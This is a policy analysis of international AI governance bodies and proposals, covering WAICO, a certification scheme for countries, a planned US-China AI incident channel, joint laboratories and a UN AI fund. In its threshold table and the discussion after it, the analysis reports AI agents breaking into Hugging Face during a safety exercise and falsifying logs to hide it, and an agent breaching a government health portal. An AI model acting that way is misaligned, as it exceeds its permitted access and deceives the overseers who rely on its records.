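CGTN presents WAICO as China's response to a call from the Global South to bridge the digital divide. The claim has some basis, since many developing countries want help building capacity and belong to neither the G7 nor the Network. WAICO offers them founding membership.

The organization also serves China's interests. In his speech in Shanghai, Xi compared international cooperation on AI to a symphony rather than a solo by one country, and objected to stretching the idea of national security. He was very probably referring to American limits on advanced chip sales to China. An organization based in Shanghai gives China a place to make this case to governments likely to be sympathetic.

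WAICO looks more like a rival to the groups that leave China out, such as the Network, than to the UN. It would compete directly with the Network only if it began to test models or write its own technical methods. WAICO is not openly a rival to the UN. Its agreement cites the purposes of the UN Charter, Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing, and China voted for the UN Panel's members.

Governments do not seem to think they must choose a side. Indonesia is a founding member of WAICO and also belongs to the Hiroshima process's Friends Group. Competition between the powers may bring such a country offers of training and equipment from both sides. Problems would come later if the two sides adopted incompatible rules and a developer or a small ministry had to follow both.

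The host's influence is a more immediate concern. *International AI Institutions* describes a proposal by Erdélyi and Goldsmith for an International AI Organisation in a neutral country, to limit political conflict. Shanghai does not meet that condition. The Safety Report's dependence on Britain is a similar weakness, but independent experts control its text. WAICO's members could reduce the concern by publishing its budget and voting rules and choosing a leader from outside China.

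### What sorting by function leaves out

The three cases differ most in features that the typologies treat as secondary, such as how long a body lasts, which countries can join and who leads it.

Longevity is the simplest feature to add to a typology. A summit series and a permanent organization can both help governments agree, but a summit series can end without any government deciding to end it, if nobody hosts the next summit. However, a temporary forum can set up another body and leave the daily work to people better suited to it. A typology could note, next to each function, whether anyone is responsible for the work between meetings.

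Regional scope is harder to describe, because the convention's preamble calls for a "globally applicable legal framework" but a country that did not help draft it can join only after it enters into force, and only with the unanimous consent of its parties. China therefore could not sign today. According to the review, smaller groups should reach deeper agreement than global ones, which risk agreeing only on what their least willing members will accept. The treaty fits that expectation poorly, since most of the world was left out of the drafting and the text still contains broad exemptions. The drafters probably accepted these partly so that governments with very different attitudes to regulation, such as the EU and the United States, could agree to the same text.

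This leads The Loop to doubt that UN negotiations would produce a binding treaty. It compares the likely problems to those of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The comparison is useful for any AI treaty that the main AI powers might refuse to join. It fits the European convention less well, because the United States signed that treaty, and the missing ratifications are from countries that have mostly said they support it.

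Rivalry is the most serious omission because bodies with the same function can work against each other. Maas and Villalobos did discuss whether a forum should include China, and warned that excluding it might produce a fractured regime. They also noted an American commission's proposal for an Emerging Technology Coalition, which would offer alternatives to Chinese digital infrastructure. Their typology puts this coalition under political consensus-building, which also fits the UN Dialogue and would probably fit WAICO. Judged by function alone, three such bodies would count as three successes for the model, even if each made agreement between the United States and China less likely.

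The Carnegie paper's idea of a regime complex fits this better, since bodies in a regime complex are expected to overlap. But the term does not distinguish friendly overlap from hostile overlap. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a bilateral dialogue on AI, outside the summits, the treaty and WAICO.

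## Proposals for an international AI agency with powers to monitor and enforce

None of the international bodies that governments have created for AI since 2023 can inspect a developer or penalize a country for lax rules. Scholars proposed several that could, ranging from an organization that reviews national laws to one that sends inspectors into data centres.

### What an agency would do

The Advanced AI Governance Organization, the rule-making body in the four-model typology, might also monitor whether states followed its rules. Ho and colleagues suggested that members could get computing power and access to advanced AI in return for taking part. Members could also refuse AI from countries that the organization had not certified, much as states close their airspace to flights from countries without ICAO certification.

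Inspections would be harder to agree on. A state that lets foreigners into its data centres may reveal secrets to an adversary, and it may still fear that others are secretly cheating. The amount of computing power that advanced AI needs could help, because it makes large projects easier to track. Automated tools might also check a training run, the process in which a model learns from data, without revealing its contents. But governments would still have to negotiate the arrangements. Ho and colleagues pointed out that talks on verification were fraught for chemical weapons and failed for biological ones.

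The seven-model typology treats enforcement and emergency response as separate models. The UN Advisory Body decided against recommending an agency but sketched one that would combine the two. According to the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), such an agency could set safety standards, monitor systems that threaten international peace or human rights, investigate reported incidents, verify that states keep their obligations and coordinate emergency responses.

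### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a less intrusive scheme in detail. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states and leave the supervision of companies to national regulators. Three of the paper's twelve authors also co-wrote the four-model typology, and one co-wrote the seven-model review.

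To get a certificate, a country would have to adopt and enforce AI regulations that meet international standards. Certified states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and stop exporting specialized chips and other AI inputs to those countries. The scheme excludes systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes, because its designers expected these to need different rules.

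The IAIO would not need the power to punish, because its members would do that through their trade policies. In a weaker version of the scheme, each member would decide for itself whether to apply the bans. In a stronger version, a country would have to write the bans into its own law before it could get a certificate. The stronger version addresses a common weakness of sanctions, which is that every country would rather leave the cost to others. A member could avoid the cost only by changing its law and risking the loss of its certificate.

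Trager, Kreps and Harack's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* also suggests that a few major states could start the scheme without a global agreement and use the trade restrictions to draw in the rest.

### The scheme applied to an imagined country

Suppose a country called Norland exports $10 billion worth of cars a year, all with driving software that its own companies developed. Norland has no AI regulator. The founding members of the IAIO buy $6 billion of these exports.

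1. The founding members agree on their standards. Developers must, for example, get a licence before releasing an advanced system and compensate anyone it harms.
2. The IAIO reviews Norland's laws, finds neither licences nor a regulator, and refuses to certify the country.
3. The members stop importing Norland's cars, because the ban covers goods that contain uncertified AI as well as the software itself. They also stop selling Norland advanced chips.
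4. Norland's government compares the loss of $6 billion in sales with the cost of a regulator, say $50 million a year. It passes a law and hires the staff.
5. The IAIO checks the law and whether the regulator really does turn down unsafe systems, then issues a certificate.
6. Norland gets its markets back. It must now apply the same bans to other uncertified countries, which makes staying outside the scheme a little more expensive for them.

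The outcome depends on the comparison in step 4. If the founding members had bought only $30 million worth of cars, Norland could have saved money by staying out. So the founders would have to include some large importers. The scheme would have the least influence over a country with a huge home market and its own chips. The United States is such a country, and China is trying to become one.

Customs officers would also struggle to apply the import ban. They could identify a car that runs on Norland's software, but not one whose engineers had used an uncertified chatbot to design the brakes. A ban on both cars could affect almost any manufactured product, while a ban on only the first would let through a lot of uncertified AI.

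Poor countries could lose trade over risks that come mostly from richer countries, because they are the least likely to have an AI regulator. Trager and colleagues hope the IAIO can spread AI's benefits and give affected communities a voice. It would probably also have to help poorer countries pay for regulators.

### Where the IAEA and ICAO comparisons break down

ICAO is one precedent for the certification scheme, and proposals for inspecting data centres draw on the IAEA. The UN Advisory Body thought AI governance could learn from both agencies but explained why neither would be easy to copy.

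| Agency | What makes its work possible | How AI differs |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Nuclear energy involves specific materials and well-defined processes | "AI" is a vague term that covers an extremely wide range of uses |
| IAEA | States control much of the material and infrastructure | Companies as well as states have the most powerful capabilities |
| IAEA | Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide | Weapons based on AI may be neither |
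| ICAO | Civilian and military uses of aircraft are easy to separate | General-purpose AI has no such clear dividing line |
| ICAO | An established network of national authorities applies its rules | Most governments have no AI rules to apply |

The IAEA comparison fits the most advanced AI better than AI in general. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialized chips, which only a few countries can make and which inspectors could count. But Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1 million in four years. As training gets cheaper, inspectors might detect the first developer of a dangerous capability but miss later ones.

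The lack of a clear line between civilian and military AI is a serious problem for the certification scheme. A government could move a risky project to its defence ministry, where the rules would not apply, and keep its certificate. The shortage of national regulators matters less, because the scheme is meant to give countries a reason to create them.

An AI agency may be able to copy the enforcement method of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) more easily than the content of its aviation standards. A plane from New York can land in Geneva without a new safety audit because the United States and Switzerland follow the same standards, and a country that ignores them can lose access to other countries' markets.

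### No inspectorate, and an alert channel still in preparation

No international institution enforces rules on AI developers or on the governments that host them, so the enforcement model is graded "no body". The Hiroshima process only publishes companies' voluntary reports, and the Network's guidance is not binding.

The best counterexample is the EU's AI Office, which enforces binding rules on developers in 27 countries, although the EU acts here as a single jurisdiction with its own legislation and market. The IAIO would have treated the EU as one of the authorities to certify.

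For emergency response, the nearest arrangement is a planned channel between the United States and China. The two governments announced the channel and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits after Presidents Trump and Xi met at the White House in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical. The main difference is that the American one refers to "SI", for superintelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind.

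The technology analyst Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to be useful, each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the alerts. Triolo thinks an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country would be a likely reason for a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

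These thresholds need to be low enough that officials get the first alert before the damage has spread, but not so low that they get one for every misbehaving agent and may begin to ignore them. Each government would also have to trust the other not to use a warning to find weaknesses in its systems.

The two sides made some progress in November, but not much of it concerned the channel:

- On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries expected to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
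- On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.
- On 19 November, Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They expect to meet again in Miami in December.
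- On 20 November, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement.

The military understanding is the most substantial result so far. It goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the evidence for the new understanding is Bessent's description. China's foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but did not refer to limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A commander could arguably satisfy the rule by approving a list of a thousand targets in one minute.

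Emergency response also gets the grade "no body" for now, because neither government appears to have announced that the channel is working, and the presidents' talks have not yet produced an agreed text on how to handle an AI emergency. It is arguably a partial fit already, since the model includes keeping relations between states stable and the talks may be helping with that. If the channel opens, it will be a clear partial fit, because it would let the two governments warn each other without committing them to a joint response. It could be more useful than that grade suggests, because these two countries dominate AI development.

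### Why there is no agency

States have accepted foreign inspectors when they got enough in return. According to the United Nations report, 182 states have signed comprehensive safeguards agreements with the IAEA, which in return helps them use nuclear technology peacefully. Nobody has made governments a comparable offer on AI, so their reluctance to accept AI inspectors is plausible but largely untested. However, the Advisory Body found that member states had little interest in an expensive new organization of any kind.

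There is much more direct evidence of rivalry between the United States and China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organizations rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. He thought the September agreement might already be near the limit of what the two countries could agree on.

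Yet the United States and the Soviet Union both joined the IAEA at its founding, in the middle of the Cold War. Rivalry also does not explain why friendly countries have not started their own certification scheme, which would not need China's consent.

The difficulty of verification also only partly explains why governments have not created such an agency. There is good reason to doubt that inspectors could find every dangerous training run, but reviewing a country's laws doesn't require entering a data centre, and the FATF has shown that governments can review one another's rules without a treaty. Governments have not built even this milder kind of body for AI, so something else must be holding them back. Verification would become a much bigger obstacle if they tried to negotiate limits on military AI.

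Disagreement about risk probably mattered most in the early years. The people the Advisory Body consulted ranged from those who expected boundless opportunities to those who feared extinction, and it concluded that the case for an agency with enforcement powers had not been made "thus far". Views have since moved somewhat closer. American and Chinese scientists on the UN Panel put their names to a warning about catastrophic outcomes, and the two countries' presidents now want humans to stay in control. However, Trump also calls the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Even if both governments agree that a danger exists, they may disagree about how much they should give up to reduce it.

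American opposition is the best explanation for why no such agency exists today. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which rules out both the mild and strict versions of an agency. Other countries could create one without the United States, but it would have no authority over most of the leading developers.

American opposition explains the lack of an agency for only part of this period. The US government in office until January 2025 signed the Seoul statement and helped found the Network, but there was no agency then either. Most likely, too few governments wanted one in 2023 and 2024, and American opposition has since discouraged those that might have changed their minds.

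### The thresholds and the incidents of 2026

The Advisory Body accepted that its judgement might not hold if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. Governments might then, it wrote, have to consider an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. It named three developments that could justify starting a formal process. The table compares them with events up to November 2026.

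| Possible threshold | Relevant events | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| The prospect that someone will develop AI that people cannot control or contain | Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs | Arguably |
| The deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state | Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal | No, since the agent's origin was known |
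| Signs that superintelligence is emerging | Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving" | Disputed |

The case for the first threshold is fairly strong because the Advisory Body referred to the *prospect* of uncontrollable systems. Agents that enter computer systems without permission and conceal what they did make that prospect more realistic, even if people can still shut them down. But companies run safety exercises partly to discover such behaviour, and one could read the Hugging Face incident as a badly contained test.

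The threshold for superintelligence has become harder to apply, partly because the American government routinely calls all AI "superintelligence". A diplomat who reports signs of superintelligence now has to explain which meaning they intend. Wang's essay is a warning from someone who helps build the technology, but it offers one person's view rather than a measurement.

Even a clear breach of the thresholds would not oblige anyone to act, because they are suggestions and UN member states decide whether to begin a formal process. The Advisory Body proposed that the UN Panel could commission research on the question, and that governments could use a policy dialogue to share information about incidents. The Global Dialogue's first summary included nothing like this.

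The incidents and the industry's warnings have changed what governments say to each other more than what they are willing to accept. Some leading developers have asked companies and governments to coordinate the pace of AI development. Calls for stricter regulation had been growing for weeks when the United States and China announced their channel, so public concern probably helped, although neither government gave it as the reason.

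Agreeing to the channel was a real change for the United States. Its technology adviser had totally rejected global governance of AI in February, but seven months later the country agreed to discuss AI's dangers with China, its main rival. Bessent has since said that the need for "new areas of risk management" will grow as the technology advances, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the United States is still far from accepting international rules. Shortly before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

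Xi has been more cautious about AI in public, repeatedly calling for it to be kept under human control. There is no sign that he has offered to let inspectors check whether Chinese developers are keeping it under control. The incidents also do not appear to have led any other government to propose an agency with enforcement powers. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the US Congress, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but she does not speak for the administration.

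### Whether to build an agency now

Supporters of an agency can argue that AI causes harm across borders, beyond the reach of national regulators. An agent that a company is testing in one country can break into computers in another, whose government has no say in how the company runs its tests. Trager and colleagues argue that national rules alone will therefore be insufficient. International agreement can also take decades. Governments first limited chemical weapons in 1899 but did not agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention until 1993. The United Nations report warns that AI is moving too fast for such a delay, and that if governments wait for a threat to appear, they may respond too late.

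Critics have good practical arguments. International standard-setting is slow, and Ho and colleagues noted that frontier models became outdated and widely available within a year. An agency could spend years agreeing on rules for systems that nobody uses any more. It would also have to decide which of the AI tools that billions of people use are dangerous enough to control. Controlling too many would delay useful products, which is the Trump administration's main worry. An agency without the United States or China could also do harm by giving the impression that someone is overseeing AI.

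The critics are probably right about a full inspectorate for now. Their arguments are less convincing against a smaller body that would review whether countries require AI companies to report serious incidents. A reporting rule would not go out of date with each new model, and reviewers could check it without seeing a company's secrets. The United States and China will each need a rule like this anyway for their channel to work.

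A few large economies could start such a body without the United States, as Trager and colleagues suggest, but giving it any force would be harder. If the United States stayed uncertified, the import ban would apply to the American AI systems that members' companies use every day, and few governments would be willing to impose the ban.

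## Proposals for a joint AI laboratory and for sharing access and benefits

A shared laboratory or a fund for spreading AI would require less of governments than an agency with inspectors and import bans. Members would have to pay for it, but they would not have to change their laws or let outsiders into their data centres. Scholars and officials have proposed such projects for years, often under the name "CERN for AI", but governments have built very little so far.

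### Three projects with one name

Some people who call for a CERN for AI want a laboratory that makes AI safer, and others want one that makes it more capable. The phrase sometimes covers plans to bring AI to countries that lack it. According to *International AI Institutions*, Philipp Slusallek, scientific director of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, used the phrase for an open collaboration that would speed up the development and use of AI for everyone's benefit.

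In the four-model typology, the AI Safety Project conducts safety research, while the Frontier AI Collaborative both builds frontier AI and shares it. Separating these three tasks is clearer because they have very different requirements.

| | Joint safety laboratory | Joint developer of frontier AI | Partnership for access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Ways to make AI reliable and hard to misuse | Cutting-edge models under shared control | AI tools, training and infrastructure for countries that lack them |
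| Usual precedent | CERN, ITER | CERN | Gavi, the Global Fund |
| Money | Enough for top researchers and large experiments | Billions of dollars, again for each generation of models | Depends on how many countries it serves |
| Computing power | A large cluster of its own | About as much as a leading company has | Modest, if it mainly adapts existing models |
| Access to companies' models | Essential | Not needed if it trains its own | Bought from companies, or free if the models are open |

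### A safety laboratory that borrows its models

Ho and colleagues did not estimate what the AI Safety Project would cost. How much model access it would need depends on the research. Researchers can use an API, an online connection for sending requests to a model, to test whether it will explain how to make a nerve agent. To study how a model reaches its answers, they need its weights, the numbers it learned in training, but an older, less sensitive model may be enough. The laboratory could therefore do a good deal of work before any company trusted it with its newest model.

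Companies would still worry about theft, since a researcher with the model's weights could copy it. Ho and colleagues suggested restricting membership, dividing information so few people see everything, and designing internal reviews that protect secrets. They also proposed joint appointments, so a safety researcher could join the laboratory without leaving a company. The laboratory would publish its safety findings but could license profitable inventions cheaply to members.

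The comparison with CERN is weakest on equipment. CERN's members pool their money because no company would build a giant particle accelerator. AI companies already own huge computing clusters and have commercial reasons to build more, so a public laboratory would have to duplicate the equipment or borrow it.

Kaushik and Korda, cited in *International AI Institutions*, object to a related idea, a Manhattan Project for AI safety. They argue that the wartime project had a single goal, while AI researchers disagree about what making AI safe means. Such disagreement is less of a problem for a laboratory like CERN, where separate teams run differently designed experiments on the same accelerator.

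### Building frontier AI together

LAION, a network that promotes open AI research, wants the United States and its allies to build a public facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips and share the results, so that advanced AI is widely available. Miotti's proposed joint laboratory would instead be the world's only advanced AI facility. The consortium running it, MAGIC, would release only the breakthroughs it had shown to be safe, and everyone else would have to stop creating systems that require more than a set amount of computing power.

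A monopoly would need an enforcement agency to catch developers who trained large models in secret, and governments have not created one. The researcher Daniel Dewey, who suggested a similar monopoly, admitted that it might be politically intractable. The nuclear precedent is also discouraging, because the Soviet Union would not accept a 1946 United States proposal for an international authority with a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities.

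A joint developer without a monopoly would have to keep up with AI companies. In 2023, Ho and colleagues cited Anthropic's $5 billion, four-year plan as an example of the cost. Charlotte Stix's proposal for a European project might be easier to start, since a central headquarters would coordinate affiliated laboratories that did most of the research. But this arrangement suits many medium-sized projects better than one enormous training run.

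### A Gavi for AI

Gavi buys vaccines in bulk, but it also sometimes promises to buy a vaccine before it exists, so that a manufacturer knows it will have a customer. The Frontier AI Collaborative could do the same for AI. It could, for example, promise $20 million for a tool that translated hospital instructions into Tigrinya with almost no dangerous errors, to be paid only if the tool passed its tests. Developers that had ignored Tigrinya because few of its speakers could pay would then have a reason to build the tool.

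Ho and colleagues gave three reasons why the market alone might not serve poorer countries. Commercial systems may not work well in local languages or conditions, they may cost too much, and companies may restrict access so tightly that local developers cannot adapt the systems.

Vaccines are easier to share than AI, though. A dose still works if its maker later stops supplying the buyer, but an AI service needs electricity, an internet connection and a supplier that keeps it running. AI can also be used for cyberattacks, a risk that vaccines don't carry.

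Some proposals would share AI only with countries that accept conditions. Stafford and Trager compare this to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons get help with peaceful technology. They argue that a country far behind in AI would gain more from a share of the leader's technology than from a race it expects to lose. The bargain therefore appeals most to countries that would not have raced anyway, but China, which the United States would most want to include, reportedly believes it can catch up.

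### What governments and donors have started

The table covers the projects closest to these proposals. It omits the Network's joint testing, which partly fits the idea of joint research but is not a laboratory.

| Project | Money | Members | Progress | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint safety laboratory | None | None | Proposals only | No body |
| Joint developer of frontier AI | None | None | Proposals only | No body |
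| UN Global Fund for AI | Target of $3 billion | None | A report on how to finance it | No body |
| UN capacity-building network | No budget announced | More than 20 countries have nominated centres | Nominations | No body |
| Current AI | $400 million at launch | Nine countries, with companies and foundations | Launched in 2025 to make grants | Partial fit at most |
| InvestAI (EU) | Goal of €200 billion | The EU | An investment plan | No body |

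The UN Advisory Body recommended a fund and a network in September 2024. The network would give researchers and social entrepreneurs training, data, computing power, online courses and fellowships, according to GZERO Media. The fund would collect public and private donations and spend them in countries with few resources for AI.

Governments responded cautiously to the proposed fund. In the Global Digital Compact, they asked the Secretary-General only for voluntary financing options that took it into account, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* page. He delivered the options in July 2025.

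### How the UN fund would work

The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". The fund would concentrate on the lowest tier, where power supplies and internet connections are unreliable and structured data and expertise are scarce. It would help these countries write a national AI strategy and reach a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and models. In 2024, 59% of UN member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

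A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and representatives of recipient countries would guide the fund, and independent experts would assess its investments. The fund could copy the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria by tying payments to results. A country might get one payment for a plan and the next only after training a set number of engineers. This protects donors, but the weakest governments are the most likely to miss their targets and lose the money.

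The Secretary-General suggested starting the fund with $1 billion to $3 billion, which would help a group of countries reach the second tier within two to four years. If the fund divided $3 billion equally among the 92 states that the UN counts as vulnerable, each would get about $33 million. That could pay for training and a small computing centre, but not for much of the electricity grid the centre would need. The health fund has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002, an average of nearly $3 billion a year.

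There are several ideas for raising the money:

- Large technology platforms could donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. To raise $3 billion, they would have to cover transactions worth $6 trillion at the higher rate or $30 trillion at the lower one.
- Donor countries could make binding pledges for ten to twenty years. As with Gavi's vaccine bonds, investors would provide the money immediately and the donors would repay them later.
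- Creditors could cancel some of a country's debt if it spent an equivalent amount on AI.

The United Nations cites an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. That charge is compulsory, whereas a technology company could stop donating after a bad quarter. Bonds are more dependable because donors' pledges are legally binding. They suit training and power lines better than chips, which would be obsolete long before donors finished paying for them.

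Two years after the Advisory Body recommended the fund, it was still a proposal. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres set its target at $3 billion, which he described as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN Geneva, 2026). In July he was still promising detailed recommendations. In September, dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) listed the fund among the things he had called for.

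The network has made slightly more progress. Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reports that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres to take part by July 2026. A government can nominate a university it already pays for, which costs much less than giving to a fund. The grade could rise quickly once the centres start training people from other countries.

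### Current AI and the European plans

Current AI opened at the Paris summit in February 2025 with founding money from the French government, Google, Salesforce, several foundations and others. *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (Current AI, 2025) lists its country partners as Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. Current AI hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to Fortune (2025).

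Current AI resembles Gavi more in its mix of public and private donors than in its work. The partnership planned to fund better datasets in fields such as health and education, open-source tools, and ways to audit AI. Anyone could use the results, which would help a Nigerian developer who already has a computer and an internet connection. But Current AI did not set out to buy AI services for particular countries or build the infrastructure to run them.

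It is therefore at most a partial fit for the distribution of benefits. A critic could argue that no body fits, because the launch announcement lists aims, not results. The case for a partial fit depends on what the grants produce and who uses it.

The European Commission compared its InvestAI plan, announced the same week, to a CERN for AI. The plan included €20 billion for "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, roughly the size that LAION had asked for. The comparison has some basis, because CERN also provides a machine that visiting scientists use for their own experiments. But InvestAI is closer to industrial policy than to either of the joint laboratories, because the Commission wants European companies to build competitive AI with these computers, whereas CERN has no product to sell.

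InvestAI's €200 billion is a target for public and private investment combined, so it is not directly comparable with Current AI's $400 million. The United Nations warned that several recent AI funding announcements did not make clear where the money would come from. One example is the $60 billion fund that African governments and their partners resolved to set up in early 2025. Even if that fund reached every country in Africa, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing from the recent announcements.

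### Sixteen hours of Amazon's spending

Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion on capital investment in 2026, as Fortune reported that July in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*. At that rate, the company spends as much as Current AI's starting budget in about 16 hours and as much as the UN fund's $3 billion target in five days.

Amazon's budget includes warehouses and other spending that has little to do with AI, but the gap would still be enormous without it. This gap is an almost decisive obstacle to a joint developer of frontier AI. A group of governments would have to spend tens of billions of dollars to compete and explain to voters why the money should not go to their own country's companies.

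The funding gap matters much less for an access partnership, because teaching officials to write an AI strategy costs very little compared with training a frontier model. A safety laboratory falls in between, because a few hundred million dollars could pay for useful research on existing models but not for the largest experiments.

### Dual use, weak infrastructure and company control

Ho and colleagues worried that a Collaborative would spread dangerous as well as useful technology. The risk depends on what it shares. Anyone can already download an open-weight model, so giving one to a health ministry adds almost no risk. The risk is greater in their more ambitious plan for the Collaborative to use frontier AI to find security flaws in critical infrastructure, because a model that is good at finding these flaws is also good at attacking the same systems.

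American export controls ended the EU's access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which suggests that this problem is serious. If the US government will not let its allies keep access to such a model, it is unlikely to give access to a partnership of a hundred countries.

The second worry, that poor countries would lack the means to use AI, has the most evidence. The UN fund's designers apparently agree, because they would spend much of the money on skills, data and planning. Their report also gives encouraging examples. In remote parts of Nepal, for example, an organization called Possible set up telehealth hubs with donated equipment and trained community health workers to use AI-assisted diagnosis.

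The United Nations reports that over 87% of the officials who completed a German training programme "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". Officials rarely implement a national strategy alone, so the figure probably counts people who worked on one. It also does not show what would have happened without the course.

Company control is a problem for the access partnership as well as the safety laboratory. The UN report suggests that companies could offer services at cost or below market rates in return for access to new markets and talent. This would keep initial costs low, but a country that builds its clinics around one company's discounted service may have little choice but to pay full price when the discount ends. Open models would reduce this dependence, and the report recommends them because local developers can adapt them without paying for a new model or an expensive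 licence. Recipients would often have to accept a less capable system, but that seems worthwhile for crop advice or medical records.

### What nobody has tried

None of these proposals has been tried at full scale. Governments have never seriously tried to negotiate a monopoly for AI, though the history of the nuclear monopoly plan suggests that rivals may struggle to agree on one. They have not opened a joint laboratory either, so it is unknown whether companies would supply one with models. The UN fund is in progress, and its slow start suggests limited interest from donors but does not yet show whether the grants would work.

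National institutes are probably a better explanation for the lack of a joint safety laboratory than American opposition to global regulation, since a laboratory would not regulate anyone. The British taskforce that Ho and colleagues saw as a possible start for joint research became Britain's own AI safety institute. Once a government has its own researchers and its own agreements with companies, it has less reason to pay for a shared laboratory and wait for other members to agree on what to study.

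The access partnership would be the easiest of the three to test. A few donors could pay for a trial in five or six countries, using open models, without permission from the US government or any frontier developer. They could compare the results with what a ministry achieves by spending the same money on electricity or teachers. Ho and colleagues raised that question in 2023, when they doubted that a Collaborative would promote development better than the alternatives.

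## Whether the typologies shaped the designs

By the end of 2023 scholars had described all the main options, and governments went on to build a scientific panel but not an inspectorate or a joint laboratory. Governments may have chosen a model from the typologies, or they may have arrived at a similar design for their own reasons. Comparing the finished bodies with the models cannot show which happened.

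### Five kinds of evidence

Evidence that a paper influenced an institution ranges from weak to strong:

1. The institution resembles a model in the paper. This is very weak evidence here, because the seven-model typology is broad enough to cover almost any international body.
2. The paper came out before the founders made their decisions. Timing can rule influence out, but it cannot show that influence occurred.
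3. Someone who wrote the paper also helped design the institution. That person may have taken ideas from the paper, or may have held them before writing it.
4. The founders cite the paper. They must then have known of it, although people also cite papers in support of decisions they have already made.
5. The institution has a feature that appears in the paper and that the founders are unlikely to have found anywhere else.

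Teachers also look for unusual features when they suspect copying. Two pupils who make the same strange mistake probably shared their work, whereas matching correct answers don't prove that they did.

Research organizations like to report when their work is cited. Robert Trager, a co-author of the four-model typology, was affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* makes the easily checked claims that experts had cited a different paper, on regulating frontier AI, in testimony to both houses of the US Congress, and that a GovAI study of open-source models would form the basis of an OECD report.

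### The Advisory Body's survey of research

Scholars' ideas had the best chance of influencing the UN, because the UN Advisory Body was an obvious channel for them. Secretary-General António Guterres convened it for twelve months from 26 October 2023 to recommend how the world should govern AI. It had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations, and they served in a personal capacity.

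Guterres proposed the Advisory Body in 2020, before the typologies were published, so they cannot explain why it existed. In the body's terms of reference, the UN also mentioned "a new international agency for the governance of artificial intelligence" and invited detailed advice on the agency's functions, form and timeline. The UN was therefore already thinking about institutions when the members first met.

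Kaye (2024), in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, pointed out that the interim report appeared only two months after the Body was formed. The members could hardly have done much original research on institutions in that time. In the report, published in December 2023, they wrote that they had drawn on "a survey of existing research on AI governance". They had also compared nine existing initiatives, including the EU's AI Act and China's interim rules on AI services. They named the initiatives but not the research. The two typologies, which had come out that July and September, were natural choices for such a survey, but the passage doesn't show whether the members used them.

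The members identified seven functions and ranked them by institutional "hardness", apparently how much authority an institution would need to perform them. The table pairs each function with the closest of the seven models and what the Advisory Body recommended the following year. The pairings are approximate.

| Function, from softest to hardest | Closest of the seven models | Recommendation in 2024 |
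|---|---|---|
| Assessing where AI is heading | Scientific consensus-building | Scientific panel |
| Making national approaches compatible and grounding them in international norms | Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Policy dialogue |
| Developing standards and safety frameworks | Coordination of policy and regulation | Standards exchange |
| Helping people develop and use AI, for example through liability rules | None | AI data framework, in part |
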